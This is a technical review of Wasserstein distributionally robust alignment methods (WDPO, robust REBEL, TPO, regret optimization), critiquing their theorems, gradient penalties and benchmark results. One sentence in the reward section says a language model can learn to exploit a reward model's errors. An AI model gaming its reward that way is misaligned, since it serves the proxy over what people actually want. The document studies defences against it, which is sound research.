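This is logistic regression without an intercept, with the difference in features as the input. If the transport cost is the Euclidean distance the input moves, and labels cannot change, the order-1 robust loss is the average DPO loss plus $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_2$. If the features are bounded, the robust loss is at most this sum. So for the policies the theorems cover, this version of WDPO is DPO with an ordinary penalty on moving the weights away from the reference.

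### What the convergence theorems bound

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues bounds the distance between the weights that WDPO learns from $n$ comparisons and those it would learn from unlimited data. This distance shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. The theorem shows that the learned weights converge as data accumulate, but it isn't a target guarantee, because it doesn't show how well the resulting model would serve a particular new population.

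The constants in the bound are large. With $\beta=0.1$, ten features, weight vectors of length at most 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is uninformative until the sample exceeds about 1.7 million comparisons, because below that size it is greater than 2, the most that two such vectors can differ.

The theorem also requires that, under every distribution in the ball, the two responses differ on average in every direction of the feature space. This coverage condition limits the radius. Suppose the Wasserstein distance is based on the Euclidean distance that the two responses' features move, and intermediate features are possible. The adversary can then remove all differences in the least varied direction by moving both responses to their midpoint along it. With 100-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, an order-2 radius of 0.14 is always enough to do this, although the vectors for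 two responses can be as far as 2 apart.

An intermediate step in the proof gives a bound closer to what a user would want. For a single fixed model, with probability $1-\delta$, the robust loss on the sample is within $K\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the robust loss around the source, where $K$ is the largest possible loss. With the values above and 10,000 comparisons, this margin is about 0.012. The bound would be a ball guarantee, and it would apply equally to a model trained by ordinary DPO.

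But Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the argument, which bounds the error for a fixed model and a fixed $\gamma$, then applies that bound to a model and a $\gamma$ that depend on the data. Their proof covers all models and all values of $\gamma$ at once, so their bound depends on the number of features $d$.

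Sahu and Wells study robust versions of REBEL, a method that repeatedly generates pairs of responses and trains the model so that changes in its log-probabilities match differences in reward. The adversary moves the prompt, the responses and the reward difference. The loss is a squared error, so for log-linear policies the order-2 problem with fixed rewards is again a penalized one, with a penalty on the distance from the previous round's weights. Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks like $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 100$ features and $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 before constants. They conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency here, under coverage and some technical conditions. In their introduction they extend the fast rate to WDPO, but in their conclusion they only conjecture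 it for methods based on DPO.

### The penalty that the software computes

A search for the worst-case text is impractical during the training of a large model. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the worst case with the steepness penalty for order 2, which approximates it when the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They then change the penalty twice more. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which have no gradient, so the software differentiates with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. And because averages over a few examples are noisy, it drops the square root and minimizes

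$$\ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\,\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|_2^2 .$$

The last step relies on the inequality $\sqrt a\le a$, which holds only for $a\ge1$. If the mean squared gradient is 0.01, the new penalty is a tenth of the old one, so it isn't an upper bound.

The squared penalty is better justified because it approximates the method of Sinha and colleagues with the multiplier fixed at $\gamma=1/(4\rho)$, which is 50 for $\rho=0.005$. A certificate would still require a bound on how quickly the network's gradient can change, and neither paper computes that bound. Without it, the squared penalty is an ordinary penalty on steepness, with no computed bound on the loss over any ball.

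The robust version of REBEL uses the same squared penalty, and its implementation raises another problem. At the start of DPO training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero for every text. Changing the text cannot change the loss, so the correct gradient is zero. Sahu and Wells differentiate through the embeddings of the model being trained. If the reference's probabilities are held constant, the penalty is positive from the start, as if the adversary could give the two models different texts.

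### Experiments with new preferences

In the clearest test of a change in preferences, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences weighted 10% on anger and 90% on fear. They then raised the weight on anger in steps. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable.

This success is hard to attribute to the Wasserstein ball. The shift changes which responses people prefer, but the gradient penalty accounts only for small changes to the embeddings, with the preference fixed. Staying closer to the reference model would also flatten the curve, and the experiment doesn't include DPO with a larger $\beta$ to test this explanation.

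In a second test, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and coherence separately. Both robust methods scored higher than DPO on all five evaluation objectives, three of which were not used in training.

The third experiment trained larger models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on six public benchmarks.

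| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO stopped early | 48% | 8% | 28% |
| 1B, WDPO ($\rho=0.01$) | 52% | 9% | 29% |
| 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 56% | 8% | 29% |
| 3B, DPO | 55% | 8% | 33% |
| 3B, WDPO | 62% | 6% | 34% |
| 3B, KLDPO | 74% | 19% | 39% |

$\tau$ controls how strongly KLDPO favours comparisons with high losses. The benchmarks measure abilities, not the preferences of a new population. WDPO's average score is about one point higher than that of early stopping, the one ordinary form of regularization included in the comparison. There is no WDPO result for an 8-billion-parameter model because WDPO needs two gradient computations per step.

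Sahu and Wells trained on prompts from HelpSteer2 and tested on prompts from HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A model wins a comparison if it favours the preferred response more than the reference model does.

| Method | Wins, 1B model | Wins, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
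| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, Kullback–Leibler | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The reported uncertainties are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, about as large as WDPO's gain over DPO. WDPO comes last among the robust methods in every group. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared adversaries only reweight comparisons, which may suit this problem better because, if people with the new tastes are already in the training data, the shift is a change in their proportions. The measure also doesn't account for the size of a preference or test the responses the models write. As in the earlier paper, $\beta$ was the same for all versions of DPO, so the results don't show how well ordinary DPO would have done with a better-chosen $\beta$.

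### Separate budgets for labels, prompts and groups

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that only the preference should be treated as uncertain, instead of moving the whole comparison, because more data will reduce the uncertainty about prompts and responses but not the disagreement among people.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows several kinds of shift but gives each its own ball. The adversary can change the proportions of known groups of users, move the embeddings of prompts within a group, and flip preference labels, but it cannot change the candidate responses. The distance between any two groups is 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the worst group's share by at most 10 percentage points.

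Flipping a label also has a transport cost of 1. As in logistic regression, a flip raises the loss on a comparison with positive margin $m$ by exactly $m$, so a label budget of 0.1 changes the loss to $\log(1+e^{-m})+0.1m$. This is lowest at $m=\log9\approx2.2$, where the model predicts the recorded preference with 90% probability. For positive margins, this loss is identical to label smoothing, an ordinary remedy for overconfidence that treats each label as 90% certain. The prompt ball uses a fixed penalty, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues.

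Jian and Yang prove that the error in the weights shrinks like $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. They again assume log-linear policies and coverage, and the coverage must hold even after the adversary has moved the prompts. They report results better than or competitive with those of standard and robust DPO under several shifts, but the groups must be known. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects only against a change in the prompts, measured by total variation. This is the Wasserstein distance when any two different prompts are equally far apart, so it ignores how similar prompts are.

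### Moving the rewards

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) therefore let the adversary change the reward scores of all possible responses to each prompt by up to $\delta$ in total. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO then maximizes the expected score minus $\delta$ times the probability of the most likely response, which simply penalizes concentrating probability on one response.

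The penalty does not depend on which response has the highest score. Suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$. The table compares three ways of choosing among them.

| Method | Probabilities | Worst expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Least worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

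The last column gives a target guarantee. If the true average scores differ from the reward model's by at most 2 in total, the third policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove regret bounds for both robust methods under the same kind of condition, for policies that stay close to the initial one. The exact solution for each prompt assumes the model can choose its probabilities separately for every prompt, but a real network shares its weights across prompts.

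The experiment fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. One reward model guided the training, and a second, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of comparisons, scored the results. The best improvement in the second model's score was 0.79 for Wasserstein DRO, 1.20 and 1.27 for the standard training methods PPO and GRPO, 1.43 for the regret method with a budget that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and 1.17 for a simpler regret method. The baselines included averages of several reward models, but the training losses contained no explicit penalty on divergence from the initial model, the usual safeguard in RLHF. The second reward model never supplied a training signal, but it helped to set the initial budget and tune the other settings, so the regret method used some information about its target.

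### How far away is a new user?

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists selection bias, drift over time and differences between annotators as reasons why preferences in deployment may differ from those in training. If only the labels change, we can calculate the distance. In Sahu and Wells' version of the emotion experiment, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 0.2 for anger and 0.9 for fear, and response B scores 0.9 for anger and 0.2 for fear. Under the training mixture, 64% of choices favour A, compared with 33% among people who care only about anger. If flipping a label costs 1, this pair contributes 0.30 to the distance.

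The probabilities always lie between 27% and 73%, so no pair can contribute more than 0.46, and a budget of 0.46 per pair would cover every mixture of the two emotions. But that budget would also let the adversary bring every preference to an even split, so a flexible model would do best to leave all margins at zero and learn nothing. This is the same collapse as in robust logistic regression, and avoiding it requires knowing which preferences are likely to change.

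Other changes are harder to measure. A question in Finnish and its English translation usually have different numbers of tokens, so the Euclidean distance between their embeddings is undefined without a rule for matching their tokens. A change of task is also hard to measure, because two requests about the same document can share nearly all their words and need entirely different answers. In a long session, the prompt includes the model's own earlier responses, so training changes the distribution of prompts. Robust REBEL collects new responses in every round but draws its prompts from a fixed distribution.

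Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells report the Wasserstein distance of the shifts in their experiments, so we can't tell whether the balls set by their choices of $\rho$ would contain those shifts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar. Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring a shift, by estimating the total difference between their two reward models on a small set of prompts. However, they use only sampled responses, and the second reward model is itself a substitute for people.

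### Tasks learned from a prompt

Distance is easier to define for the tasks in *Bigger Is Safer*, which the model learns from its prompt. Each task is a linear regression with its own weight vector, and the adversary shifts the distribution of these vectors. If the vectors follow a normal distribution with 16 independent coordinates, raising each standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 moves the distribution an order-2 Wasserstein distance of $\sqrt{16\cdot0.5^2}=2$, the same as moving the mean by 2.

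The paper bounds the worst expected loss within a radius $\rho$ by

$$\text{ordinary loss}+C_1\rho\sqrt{d/m}+C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+\text{a term of order }1/N,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $m$ the size of an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the prompt) and $N$ the number of examples. This is a ball guarantee for a model with ordinary pretraining. It implies that the largest tolerable shift grows at least like $\sqrt m$. The second term doesn't depend on $N$, so the bound doesn't show that more examples can make up for a large shift.

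The researchers checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the model they studied is far simpler than a deployed assistant. It has a single layer of linear attention, without the other usual components of a transformer, and pretraining must reach the global optimum. There, its predictions exactly match those of ridge regression, whose formula doesn't contain $m$. Two models of different sizes that both reach the optimum would therefore make the same predictions, so it is unclear why the larger one should be safer.

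In simulations with head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly like $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root, even though the data were less regular than the theory assumes. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support, and size could make a model more robust only if the model was already able to learn from examples.
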